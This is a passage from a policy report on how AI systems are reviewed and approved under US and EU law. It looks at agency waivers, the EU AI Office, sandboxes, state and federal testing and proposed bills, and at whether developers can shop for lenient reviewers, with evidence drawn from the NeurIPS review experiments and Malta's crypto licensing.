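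The waiver rules are fairly strict. The chief AI officer must explain in writing, for the specific system, why compliance would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Brookings notes that the memo kept the previous administration's waiver process but explicitly required agencies to disclose waivers publicly. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) partly extends this requirement to secret uses. An agency that withholds a use from its public inventory must still publish how many such uses have waivers and how many requirements it has waived for each.

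The agency's own chief AI officer does the "central" tracking and reports to OMB. The memo also makes that officer responsible for promoting AI adoption, so the person who grants exceptions has a reason to be generous with them. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the risk rules altogether.

Agencies seem to use waivers very little. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that the Department of Energy was one of the only agencies with a waiver in use, which exempted a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. Around the deadline, the same department changed two Microsoft Copilot tools from high-impact to not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These changes removed the need for a waiver, though they may also have been correct, since office software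 seldom decides anyone's rights. The Department of Veterans Affairs, by contrast, moved four high-impact uses back to development or retired them, and reported on its risk controls for the 90 that remained in use.

FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* shows that the share of AI uses agencies called high-impact in 2025 varied widely: 59% at Veterans Affairs, 36% at Justice, 23% at Homeland Security and under 1% at Health and Human Services (HHS). The agencies do different work, so these figures alone can't show that HHS is lenient. The systems HHS relabelled are better evidence. In 2024, HHS listed a tool for handling reports about the safety of children released from its care. It said the tool would recommend which reports to prioritise, and classed it as safety-impacting. A very similar entry in 2025 described only extracting data and checking that forms were complete,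 and HHS decided that this use was not high-impact. HHS may have removed the prioritising function, or it may have changed only the description.

In August 2026 the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) tried to settle one such question for every agency. Its memo advises that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the data and reasoning before adopting the result (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clear instructions but objected that a tool's recommendation can weigh heavily on who gets hired. Common guidance like this leaves agencies less room to pick a convenient label, but partly by making that label the normal one. A busy official may also only glance at a ranking and count that as independent review.

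Homeland Security has given its chief AI officer broader powers. A directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on uses such as improper large-scale surveillance, according to *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, but Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, points out that they never expire and need no independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices. OMB's requirements for yearly recertification and publication cover waivers of OMB's own risk practices, so they would not obviously apply to waivers of the department's bans. The National Archives, by comparison, allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

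Publication rules also depend on agencies following them. In *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue that the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency have failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

A team that expects trouble getting a waiver can instead ask another official to find that its system isn't high-impact. This isn't forum shopping in the strictest sense, because the team is choosing between two different requests and has only one officer to ask for a waiver.

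Approvals can also carry over from one agency to another. Under the Homeland Security directive, the department must share its models across the government, and Bowman warns that another office may use a model for a mission that the original privacy analysis did not cover. OMB's memo partly addresses this by counting a significant change of purpose or context as a "significant modification", which requires a new assessment, though someone still has to recognise the change as significant.

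### One desk, written rules and a record of refusals

Most of these problems would be smaller if every project entered review through one office. That office, rather than the project team, would decide which committee reviews the medical agent and whether last year's approval still covers it. It would need authority to inspect the product, since it could do little about a misleading description if it saw nothing else. It should also report to someone who isn't responsible for launching products, which is why the chief AI officers' double role is a weakness.

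A single desk that assigns projects to committees can become a bottleneck, and teams will then call their products "pilots" or "research" to avoid it. It also gives lobbyists a single target. Written rules on which committee reviews which projects reduce both problems, because most projects can then go straight to the right committee and an odd assignment is easier to spot. The rules can also name a higher body to take cases where two committees still disagree about who should decide.

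The desk would also need a record of refusals. OMB requires federal agencies to report waivers they grant or revoke, but not requests they turn down. The annual inventory listed 3,611 AI uses at 56 agencies for 2025, according to GovExec (2026). It has fields for the vendor's name and whether a use is in development, in operation or retired, but not for why an agency retired a system. If one agency tested and rejected a company's hiring tool, the company could therefore offer it to another agency, whose staff would find no record of the refusal in the inventory.

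The record should cover withdrawn requests as well as refusals, as it does under the EU's medical device law. It should also include informal objections, since a team could otherwise collect opinions without asking for a decision, as the White House did over Libya. Keeping the description that each reviewer saw would let the next reviewer notice if a team had first described its product as a treatment tool and later as an appointment assistant.

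Even with a perfect record, a team could still launch without asking. To prevent this, the company would have to make approval a technical condition of release, so that engineers could not give the medical agent access to patients until the desk had entered a decision. If two companies share a model, as OpenAI and Microsoft did, the condition would have to bind both.

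## Where AI law leaves developers a choice of authority

Neither the European Union nor the United States sends all AI reviews through one office, as a company can. In the EU, about 2,000 public bodies may enforce the AI Act. In the US, states pass their own AI laws, while several federal agencies share the testing of the most capable models. Despite the number of authorities, there seems to be no documented case of a developer choosing one under these laws because it expected leniency. The nearest cases, OpenAI's Irish subsidiary and Uber's move to Arizona, arose under privacy and traffic law, and neither is clearly forum shopping. Predictions of forum shopping are much easier to find. Their plausibility depends on the four premises: reviewers differ, developers can choose among them, approvals are portable, and developers know where to find leniency and gain from it.

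### Europe's national authorities

National market surveillance authorities check AI systems that are already on sale. They can demand documents and data, order a company to correct or withdraw a system, and fine it. Anyone who suspects a violation can complain to them. Because they act after launch, they don't issue approvals that a developer could use in other countries. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, either its developer assesses it or, less often, a notified body certifies it.

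The EU has so many authorities because AI is used in every industry, as the law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* explains. The AI Act mostly assigns oversight to whoever already regulates the product or business, so financial regulators oversee banks' AI and device regulators oversee AI in medical devices. The authorities include Greece's recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira. Another 208 bodies, which protect fundamental rights, have some powers.

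These bodies are unlikely to all be equally strict. For example, they can demand the source code of a high-risk system under certain conditions, but CMS doubts that most of them could interpret it. An authority that can't understand the code will probably find fewer problems in it. Leniency may come from a shortage of skilled people, as with state bank examiners.

Many countries also missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, found only eight of the 27 national contact points on the European Commission's list in March 2026. The Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marks three of its eight entries (Spain, Luxembourg and Slovenia) as still awaiting a final national decision. CMS, by contrast, reports that every country complied. Both accounts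 could be right, because most of the 2,000 bodies appear to be product regulators that existed before the AI Act, and a country can have dozens of those without having decided who coordinates them.

An authority that has barely started work has no reputation for leniency, so developers can't yet know which one to choose. They also have little reason to choose yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The lack of documented forum shopping is therefore weak evidence about what will happen once those rules apply.

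### Why moving within Europe gains little

The AI Act generally makes each authority responsible for the AI systems on sale in its own country, wherever the developer is based. Marcelin contrasts this with the EU's data protection law, whose "one-stop shop" gave OpenAI a lead authority in Ireland. Under the AI Act, a company that sells a hiring tool throughout the EU can't choose a lead authority by opening an office in Dublin.

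Suppose each EU country's authorities have a 5% chance of examining a particular hiring tool in a given year. If only the developer's home country could act, the chance of an examination would be 5%, and the developer could reduce it by moving to a country with less active authorities. If all 27 countries can act and they decide independently, the chance that at least one examines the tool is 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75%, and moving barely affects it.

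That calculation is optimistic, because authorities may leave the work to one another. If the chance in each country is 1%, the total falls to 24%. Neglect is therefore a more likely failure than forum shopping, since a developer doesn't need to seek out a lenient authority if none of them is looking. But neglect in one country doesn't bind the others, so if Spain's authority finds that the tool discriminates, the developer can't use the Irish authority's silence as a defense.

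Where a developer is based still matters, because an authority elsewhere may need the local authority's help to inspect the developer's offices and records. Developers from outside the EU must appoint a representative in a member state before selling a high-risk system there, and they can pick the state. A country whose authority is slow to help others would probably be a convenient choice, but the advantage would be limited because other authorities could still keep the product off their own markets.

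### What the AI Office took over

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved part of this work to Brussels. The AI Office, already the only enforcer of the rules on general-purpose models, now also has sole authority over two kinds of AI system. The first is a system built on a general-purpose model by the model's provider or another company in the same group. The second is AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine, one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

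Counting the whole group prevents a model developer from escaping the AI Office by selling its products through a subsidiary. But the first category has exceptions for products under EU product laws, critical infrastructure, courts, and certain systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide. The results are sometimes odd:

| AI system | Who supervises its provider under the AI Act |
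|---|---|
| Hiring tool from the company that made the underlying model | AI Office |
| Identical hiring tool that a start-up builds on the same model | National authorities |
| Medical agent sold as a medical device | National authorities, whoever made the model |
| Assistant built into a very large platform | AI Office, whoever made the model |
| Software that manages a power grid's safety | National authorities, whoever made the model |

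The last row assumes that the software is not part of a very large platform. Supervision can also be split between a provider and its customers. The AI Office supervises a business that uses one of these systems only if the business belongs to the provider's group. When an unrelated employer uses a model developer's hiring tool, the AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the employer. Data protection authorities keep their own powers over both.

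A developer could thus change its supervisor by changing its product. It could license its model to an independent firm and let that firm sell the hiring tool, which national authorities would then supervise. A switch from national authorities to the AI Office also seems possible, because the exception for products applies only to the first category. If the medical agent's developer built the agent into a very large search engine, the AI Office would apparently supervise it under the AI Act, although medical device law would still apply.

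These are expensive ways to change supervisor, and a developer would need to know which supervisor was more lenient. Nobody knows yet, because the AI Office has had its new powers for only four months. But reputations can form quickly, as Judge Albright's did in Waco.

For the largest AI companies, the regulation removes most of the choice among national authorities, along with the protection that 27 independent authorities could have provided. A national authority with good reason to suspect a violation can no longer act against one of these providers itself. It can send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which has up to four months to decide whether to act and, if it won't, explain why. If the AI Office is too lenient, the whole EU is affected. The regulation requires "adequate resources" for the office, which addresses one cause of leniency, but the EU's budget process will determine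 what the office actually receives.

#### Assessment before sale

The regulation also changes who picks the assessor when a system under the AI Office needs an outside assessment before sale. The developer applies to the Commission, which must assign the work to a notified body acting on the Commission's behalf. The developer pays that body directly, and the Commission can take the work away if the body does it badly.

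This resembles the Gujarat reform, but without the random draw or the back-checks. It would have stopped the journalists with the fake hip from going from one European certifier to another to find one willing to approve it. But it will apply to very few systems, because most high-risk AI needs no outside assessment, and most of the products that do need one fall outside the AI Office's authority.

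#### Leaving the high-risk category

For many developers, the most valuable choice will be whether their system counts as high-risk. A developer whose system falls under one of the Act's high-risk uses can avoid the high-risk rules by concluding that the system poses no significant risk. The developer must document that conclusion and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the reasoning. The 2026 regulation kept the registration requirement but reduced the information developers must submit.

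The rules for AI inside a regulated product depend largely on whether it is a "safety component", a term the regulation narrowed to focus on the developer's intended purpose. A lift manufacturer could say that its software is meant to shorten waiting times, not to keep people safe. If a failure would endanger people's health or safety, the software is a safety component whatever its maker says, but someone still has to notice the danger, and the manufacturer makes the first judgment. Such relabelling is regulatory arbitrage, and it helps a developer more than a lenient supervisor would because it removes most of the rules.

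### Sandboxes

In European AI, researchers most expect forum shopping among regulatory sandboxes, where companies can develop and test AI under a plan agreed with officials. Each member state must set up at least one, alone or with other states. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* warns of "sandbox arbitrage". It argues that governments see an early sandbox as a way to attract AI businesses, and that a sandbox with a "pro-tech" reputation or an easier path may draw more applicants.

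Two of the prediction's four premises are plausible. National officials will probably differ, and developers seem likely to have some choice of where to apply. The other two premises are shakier. A company that completes a sandbox gets an exit report, which authorities and notified bodies across the EU must take "positively into account", mainly to speed up later assessments. Because the report is not a certificate and doesn't oblige anyone to accept the product, a favourable report from a lenient sandbox is only partly portable.

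The gain from a lenient sandbox also looks limited. The AI Act's sandboxes mostly leave the law in force, including data protection, consumer and product safety rules, and participants remain liable for harm to others. They get free guidance and protection from fines under the AI Act, provided they follow the plan and the officials' guidance in good faith. That protection could be worth seeking if one country's officials gave looser guidance than another's.

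Sandboxes may also attract too few developers, according to the article. Applicants may have to reveal trade secrets and show a regulator flaws it might otherwise never see. Officials can stop a test if they find a serious risk that nobody can reduce. Large companies may prefer to pay for private testing. This concern is compatible with the worry about forum shopping, because officials who are short of applicants have more reason to go easy on the ones they get.

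The evidence so far is inconclusive. In the article's June 2025 survey of the 27 countries, only Spain had an operating sandbox, so developers had no alternative to choose. Spain accepted 12 of the 44 applications in its first round, so it wasn't short of applicants. About 70% of member states have had sandboxes for financial technology, which should provide better evidence, but there is little research on what those sandboxes achieved. Some studies link a new sandbox to higher investment in financial technology, which could reflect leniency, useful guidance or a friendly signal.

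Convincing evidence of forum shopping would be a company applying to a second country after the first refused it, or similar products receiving very different exit reports. Few such cases could have appeared yet, and the European Union has now moved the deadline for opening national sandboxes from August 2026 to August 2027. The AI Office may also open a sandbox for the systems it supervises, and the Commission must adopt common rules to prevent fragmentation. Those rules could require applicants to disclose earlier refusals, which would discourage second attempts and reveal how common they are.

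A less noticed part of the regulation may leave more room for forum shopping. Member states may now allow companies to test high-risk AI in products such as cars, aircraft and machinery under real conditions, outside any sandbox. Each country that allows this writes its own framework, within minimum requirements that include a testing plan and a high level of protection. It must notify the Commission but doesn't need its approval. A company could choose the country with the easiest framework and use what it learned there elsewhere, although the permission would apply only in that country. Uber's tests in Arizona worked this way. No European equivalent is documented yet.

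### State laws and Utah's pilots

American state laws on the most advanced models mainly require disclosure. California's 2025 law and a similar one in New York require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Illinois lawmakers passed a transparency bill for the largest models, SB 315, in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. California and New York don't require permission before release, so developers have no approval to shop for. Developers could seldom avoid these laws by moving, because the laws mostly apply based on where a model is offered.

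Officials could still differ in how closely they read a safety plan, but a developer that sells nationwide has to deal with all of them and can't send its incident reports only to the most lenient state. Developers will more likely write one plan that satisfies the strictest state and use it everywhere, at least while the laws are similar.

Utah, by contrast, does give permission. Its AI policy office can agree to relax particular state rules while a company tests a product under supervision, and several of its pilots involve AI that prescribes or is working towards prescribing. The medical agent's developer might well choose Utah over a state with no such scheme. That would be mostly regulatory arbitrage, since Utah openly changes the rules for the trial.

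The permission is valid only in Utah. States regulate medicine according to where the patient is, so Utah's approval doesn't allow an agent to treat people in Nevada. Utah has about 1% of the American population, which limits both the harm from a mistaken approval and the profit a developer can make from being approved. Utah also can't waive federal law, so if the FDA considers the agent a medical device, the developer needs the FDA's permission too.

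But a pilot can affect other states without binding them. A developer could show Nevada's officials a year of results from Utah, and they could reasonably be impressed. The danger is that they might treat Utah's approval itself as evidence of safety, so that it carries over to Nevada in practice even though no law requires it. Officials who examine the results, including the cases where the agent was wrong, can benefit from Utah's experiment without adopting its standards.

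Companies have gone to Utah because it offers something most states don't, and there is no good evidence that they went because its officials are lenient. Their choice is weak evidence of how strictly the state reviews applications. A published list of the products it had refused would make that easier to judge.

### Federal testing before release

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on testing the most capable AI models before release. According to PPC Land, the Treasury works with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The NSA's director then decides, after consulting other officials, which models are powerful enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers of those models may give the government access for up to 30 days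 before releasing them to other trusted partners.

Developers can't choose a more lenient agency under this system, since the order names the agencies and gives one official the decision on coverage, but they can decline to take part. The order rules out using this framework to create a mandatory licence, so there is formally no approval to seek. Craig McDonogh, a consultant quoted by PPC Land, objects that careful companies will submit their models and careless ones will decline without consequence. If so, the government would mostly see the models that least need checking.

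Large American developers may feel they have little choice. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations expects them to participate, if only to head off stricter rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) goes further and describes a proposed licensing law as formalising what the Trump administration already does in effect. But White House pressure is a weaker guarantee than a law, because it depends on who is in office and how they feel about a particular company.

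The industry influenced the order's terms through lobbying rather than forum shopping. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days, and Trump delayed signing it after objections from his former AI adviser David Sacks and others. A company has less need to seek another reviewer if it can get the only reviewer's time cut by two thirds.

The test also leaves out most AI products. It measures cyber abilities, so it would catch a model that can break into hospital computers but not a medical agent that gives patients the wrong dose. For ordinary product risks, developers still face the older division of authority among the FDA, other federal agencies and the states.

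According to people familiar with the talks, Anthropic told the European Commission that it needed American permission to share Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities. If those accounts are right, a European reviewer with full legal authority over a model might still need the US government's permission to examine it. The Commission announced an agreement on access in June 2026.

### Three bills and one regulator

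Congress was considering three major bills on frontier AI at the start of December 2026, and none had become law. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, with a system for evaluating advanced models and power to block dangerous ones. They differ in who does the testing:

- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use.
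- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and would rely on IVOs, private auditors like California's, for testing.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also rely on IVOs, but would set no binding federal safety standards.

A single regulator therefore doesn't guarantee a single reviewer. If developers can pick their IVO under the MONITOR or FRONTIER Act, they could look for a lenient one, and the regulator's approval would rest on that IVO's work. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), which covers the July version of the bill, describes an annual report to Congress on whether IVOs were independent of the AI industry, so her colleagues seem to have seen the problem. The report could expose it after a few years, but having the regulator assign the IVOs would prevent much of it.

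The SAFE AI Act would leave developers the least choice, since government employees would do the testing. Its weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to begin, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous work almost immediately.

### Should federal law override the states?

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which is a recent change. The Trump administration has pushed for federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state rules. In June, a draft by Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte proposed preemption for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act that followed in July still included preemption, but *Congress moves at tech pace* describes it as limited to three functions, with states free to regulate how people deploy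 AI. Trahan's revised bill dropped the override of stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

Supporters of preemption mostly argue for uniformity. In a statement from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters praised the July bill for setting national standards "instead of a fifty-state" patchwork. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives the same aim. Uniform rules would save developers money, but they would do little about lenient approval. No state's view of a frontier model binds another state, so developers cannot use a lenient state's approval to avoid stricter rules elsewhere. The argument for preemption would be stronger if states began to accept one another's certificates, such as those from California's IVOs.

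Competence is a better reason to forbid states from adding their own reviewers, but it more strongly supports building a good federal one. A state office with a few staff and no access to classified tests might miss dangers that the NSA would find. One capable federal reviewer could then be stricter in practice than fifty weak state reviewers, whatever the statutes required.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the July bill would have preempted state laws at once, while the private auditing market meant to replace them would take years to set up. The override also had no expiry date. The group feared that loose drafting could extend it from catastrophic risks to state laws protecting patients and consumers. Under that broader reading, a state might have lost its power to stop the medical agent from doubling people's doses before any federal auditor had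 examined the agent.

The other objection is that preemption removes a second check. Suppose the federal regulator is the reviewer from the earlier arithmetic, which passes 10% of unsafe systems and 80% of safe ones. If its approval overrides state law, those rates apply in all fifty states. If California can require its own approval, and its reviewer is just as good and errs independently, only 1% of unsafe systems reach Californians, along with 64% of safe ones. Californians are better protected but lose a fifth of the safe systems the federal regulator would have allowed. If California's reviewer relies on the same company test results, the second check may add almost nothing.

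People who worry about over-regulation can cite the same figures. If a developer needed approval from every state, one eccentric official could block a safe product, and the cost of all those reviews would fall hardest on small companies. This is a serious argument against fifty separate licensing systems. It is weaker against today's state laws, which mostly require developers to provide information, and it could justify letting states apply stricter rules only to particular risks or uses.

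A single national approval would be valid in more places than any other kind, so a regulator that became lenient could do more harm. Developers could time their applications for a friendly administration, as some applicants for national bank charters are doing. Allowing states to pass stricter laws would limit the damage from a lenient period in Washington, though only for people in states that had passed them.

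The table below applies the four premises to each arrangement. The last column is a prediction because there is no documented forum shopping under any of the arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer | Is approval portable? | Risk of shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU national market surveillance | Mostly fixed by where the product is sold | They give no approval, and one authority's inaction doesn't bind others | Low; neglect is likelier |
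| EU AI Office supervision | Fixed by law, though product design can change it | No prior approval, but its decisions can cover the whole EU | Low while its strictness is unknown |
| EU assessment arranged by the Commission | The Commission | Yes, across the EU | Low |
| EU national sandboxes | Probably the developer | Partly, through the exit report | Moderate from August 2027 |
| EU road, air and machinery tests | The developer, by choosing a country | No, but the lessons carry over | Moderate, mostly as arbitrage |
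| US state frontier AI laws | Mostly fixed by where the model is in use | They mostly give no approval | Low |
| Utah's pilots | The developer, by deciding to apply | No, unless other states defer to Utah | Low now; higher if they do |
| US federal pre-release testing | Fixed by the executive order, but developers can decline | It gives no formal approval | Low; avoidance is likelier |
| SAFE AI Act (proposed) | The government | Not against stricter state laws | Low |
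| MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts (proposed) | Depends on who picks the IVO | Not against stricter state laws | High if developers pick |

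## Checking whether reviewers decide alike

There is hardly any evidence on whether AI reviewers would decide the same case differently. A consistency review compares different reviewers' decisions on the same or similar cases to find differences and correct them. California's auditors or Europe's national authorities would still decide their own cases, while an organiser, such as the body that designated them, checked whether they applied the same standard.

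### Ways to compare reviewers

The most direct method is for the organiser to pick some applications at random, send each one to two reviewers without telling either about the other, and compare the verdicts. AI suits this method well because two reviewers can test identical copies of a system.

Two reviewers who agree can still both be wrong. The organiser can check for this by sending every reviewer a test case with a known answer. It might take a sound version of the medical agent, make it double the dose for patients who take a particular pair of drugs, and submit it as an ordinary application. Any reviewer that approves it has made a mistake, whatever the others decide. The organiser also has to submit some sound systems, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by refusing everything. The fake hip and the fake medical trial were tests of this kind, each with a single case.

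Another option is to have a different team repeat the work on a random sample of a reviewer's past approvals, as Gujarat's back-checks did with pollution readings. The new team should see the original evidence but not the original verdict. It also shouldn't know what happened to the product later, since a fault looks obvious once it has hurt someone. Wrongful refusals won't appear in a sample of approvals, so an organiser worried about excessive strictness has to sample refusals as well.

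In a peer review, officials from other authorities read one authority's files, question its staff and judge how it works. They can notice problems that a list of verdicts would not show, such as a shortage of engineers or a rushed decision. But they give only an opinion of the authority, without a second verdict to compare with its own.

### One conference, two committees

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent a sample of its papers to two committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 with 170 papers and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment from 2021, when the conference received 9,122 papers.

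They picked 10% of the papers at random and gave each of these twice the usual number of reviewers, whom they split at random between two copies of the paper. The committees did not know about the experiment. The authors of the papers did, because they had to answer two sets of reviews. Leaving out papers that dropped out before the first reviews, the results were:

| Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|
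| Both committees accepted | 99 |
| Only the first accepted | 107 |
| Only the second accepted | 96 |
| Both rejected | 462 |
| Authors withdrew after seeing the reviews | 118 |
| Total | 882 |

The committees disagreed about 203 papers, or 23%. Because they accepted few papers, they would have agreed on many rejections by chance alone. They accepted 22.7% of papers on average, and if each had accepted papers at random at that rate, they would have disagreed about 35% of them (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). The actual figure was only about a third lower, so whether a paper was accepted depended heavily on which committee reviewed it. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

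A low rate of disagreement can be misleading. If two AI reviewers each approved 95% of applicants at random, without examining any systems, they would disagree about fewer than 10% of applicants.

NeurIPS accepted a duplicated paper if either committee recommended it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw, so the experiment also tested what happens when one approval out of two is enough. At least one committee recommended accepting 34% of the papers, compared with 23% for a single committee, and both recommended accepting only 11%. After seeing their first reviews, authors outside the experiment were 45% more likely to withdraw than those in it, probably because they had only one chance of acceptance.

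Beygelzimer and colleagues later showed the other committee's reviews to some of the officials who had disagreed. In 48% of the answers, the official said the paper was borderline. In 45% the official stood by the original decision, and in only 7% the official thought the other committee was right. Some of the disagreements were serious, with one committee finding an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous, but the two reached opposite decisions.

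The ethics check was the part of the experiment most like a safety review. Reviewers could flag a paper for specialists to examine if it raised ethical concerns. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. A conference with a single set of committees would have missed nearly half of all the papers flagged.

AI reviewers might agree more often than the NeurIPS reviewers did. Much of the disagreement at NeurIPS was about how interesting a paper was, which has no correct answer, and Cortes and Lawrence attributed about half of the variation in the 2014 recommendations to subjective opinion. Whether the medical agent doubles a dose is a matter of fact, but a reviewer still has to think to test for it and decide how many wrong doses are too many.

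For 50 papers, the authors replied only to the committee that had given the higher scores. If the design were copied for AI oversight, a developer who knew that two reviewers had its application could likewise put its effort into the friendlier one. The organiser could prevent this by having the developer submit one set of answers to both reviewers.

### Telling noise from leniency

Reviewers may disagree because of noise, meaning chance differences between one decision and the next, or because one of them is steadily more lenient. The rate of disagreement can be the same in both cases, so the organiser has to look at its direction. Suppose reviewer A alone approves *b* of the shared cases and reviewer B alone approves *c*. If only chance is at work, each disagreement is as likely to go one way as the other, and

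(*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

will lie between about −2 and 2 in 95% of comparisons. Forty disagreements that split 22 to 18 give 0.6, which is easily luck. A split of 32 to 8 gives 3.8, so A is almost certainly more lenient than B. The gap between state and federal bank examiners was of this second kind, since it ran in the same direction for 15 years.

The split at NeurIPS, 107 to 96, gives 0.8 and looks like noise. It would almost certainly have looked that way even if some reviewers were very generous, because the organisers drew new committees for every paper and a generous reviewer was equally likely to end up on either side. The experiment measured how much verdicts varied but could not have identified a lenient reviewer. To do that, an organiser has to follow named reviewers across many cases and look at each type of case separately, because a reviewer that is lenient on medical products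 and strict on hiring tools might appear average overall.

Noise and leniency need different remedies. When decisions are noisy, a refused developer may succeed by trying again (at NeurIPS, a paper that one committee did not accept had a 15% chance of being accepted by the other). The remedies are clearer criteria, more than one reviewer on close cases, and a rule that applicants disclose earlier refusals. Retraining one reviewer or assigning cases at random would achieve little, since no particular reviewer is the problem. If one office is steadily lenient, adding a second official from the same office will not help much, because that official will probably approve as well. The office may need training, more staff or closer supervision, and in the worst case it should lose the power to approve. Assigning cases at random can serve as a stopgap.

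A lopsided split shows which reviewer is more lenient but not who is right, as the state bank supervisors pointed out in their own defence. Only test cases with known answers, or what happens to the products later, can show who is right.

### The review of Malta's crypto licensing

Europe's crypto rules create most of the conditions for forum shopping. Since the end of 2024, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has required crypto firms to get a licence from a national authority, although countries could give existing firms up to 18 months to do so. A licence from any EU country lets a firm operate throughout the EU, so Hogan Lovells' *MICA CASP authorisations* describes each national authority as a gatekeeper for the whole market. In January 2025 the EU's securities regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2025), issued guidance meant to align how national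 authorities handle applications and to prevent regulatory arbitrage.

In April 2025 ESMA's board, on which the national authorities sit, ordered a peer review of how the Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA) had licensed and supervised one crypto firm. ESMA published only a summary, which did not name the firm. A month before the board's decision, The Block's *OKX could lose MiCA license* (2025) covered a report that EU regulators were examining OKX, an exchange with a Maltese licence. North Korean hackers had used OKX's tools to launder part of the $1.5 billion they stole from another exchange, Bybit. OKX denied being under investigation, and any connection with ESMA's review is conjecture.

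The reviewers came from national authorities, ESMA and the EU's banking authority. According to BusinessNow.mt, they found that Malta's MFSA fully met expectations for its staff and resources, largely met them for supervision, and only partially met them for authorisation, the decision to grant the licence. The MFSA had approved the firm with "material issues" unresolved, including the firm's business plan, conflicts of interest, governance, technology risks and controls against money laundering. The reviewers thought it should have taken more time and been more thorough. Malta thus had the expertise that lenient bank examiners often lacked, but it seems to have approved the firm too hastily.

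The MFSA (2025) welcomed the report and said it confirmed that the authority was "largely meeting expectations" overall. That is a fair average of the three grades, but the lowest was for the part that matters most to other countries, which have to accept Malta's licences. The authority also said it had made its handling of applications efficient, and hoped the review would give "further confidence to those considering licensing in Malta". So a regulator could use even a critical peer review to attract applicants.

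Christopher Buttigieg, the MFSA's head of supervision, pointed to its earlier record. More than 180 crypto firms had registered in Malta when it began licensing them under its own national rules, and only 13 ended up with a licence. That may show strictness, depending on how many of the others Malta refused and how many left. Buttigieg told BusinessNow.mt that the authority would carry out all the recommendations by the end of September 2025 and that its internal auditors would confirm this.

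Within about three months, the review found real faults in an approval that the whole EU had to accept. It could not show that Malta was more lenient than other countries, because the reviewers looked at only one firm and one authority. Germany or France might have left the same questions open. Even if they would not have, one file is not enough to tell a lenient authority from one that made an isolated mistake. Sending the same application to several authorities without telling them would have been a better test of both points.

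#### What followed

ESMA's reviewers addressed their recommendations to every national authority, not only Malta's. In September 2025 three of these authorities, the French, Italian and Austrian, said that the first months of MiCA had revealed "major differences" in supervision. In a joint paper, which Austria's FMA published, they asked for ESMA to supervise the most significant crypto firms directly, and complained that the existing rules only required national authorities to report to ESMA.

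Marie-Anne Barbat-Layani, who chaired the French authority, said without giving examples that crypto platforms were shopping around Europe for "a weak link", according to The Star's *Exclusive-France threatens to block crypto licence 'passporting' in EU regulatory fight* (2025). France might refuse to recognise other countries' licences, a step the regulator compared to an atomic weapon and admitted would be legally very complex. Refusing would have ended portability and removed much of the reason to shop, but it would also have sacrificed the single market that the licence was supposed to create.

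ESMA has also started to compare more countries at once. Asset Servicing Times' *ESMA launches CSA on CASPs’ digital operational resilience* describes a common exercise, begun in July 2026, on whether crypto firms that hold customers' assets can withstand technical failures. In such exercises, national authorities examine the same subject with a shared method. This gives a broader picture than one peer review, although each authority may be examining firms it licensed itself.

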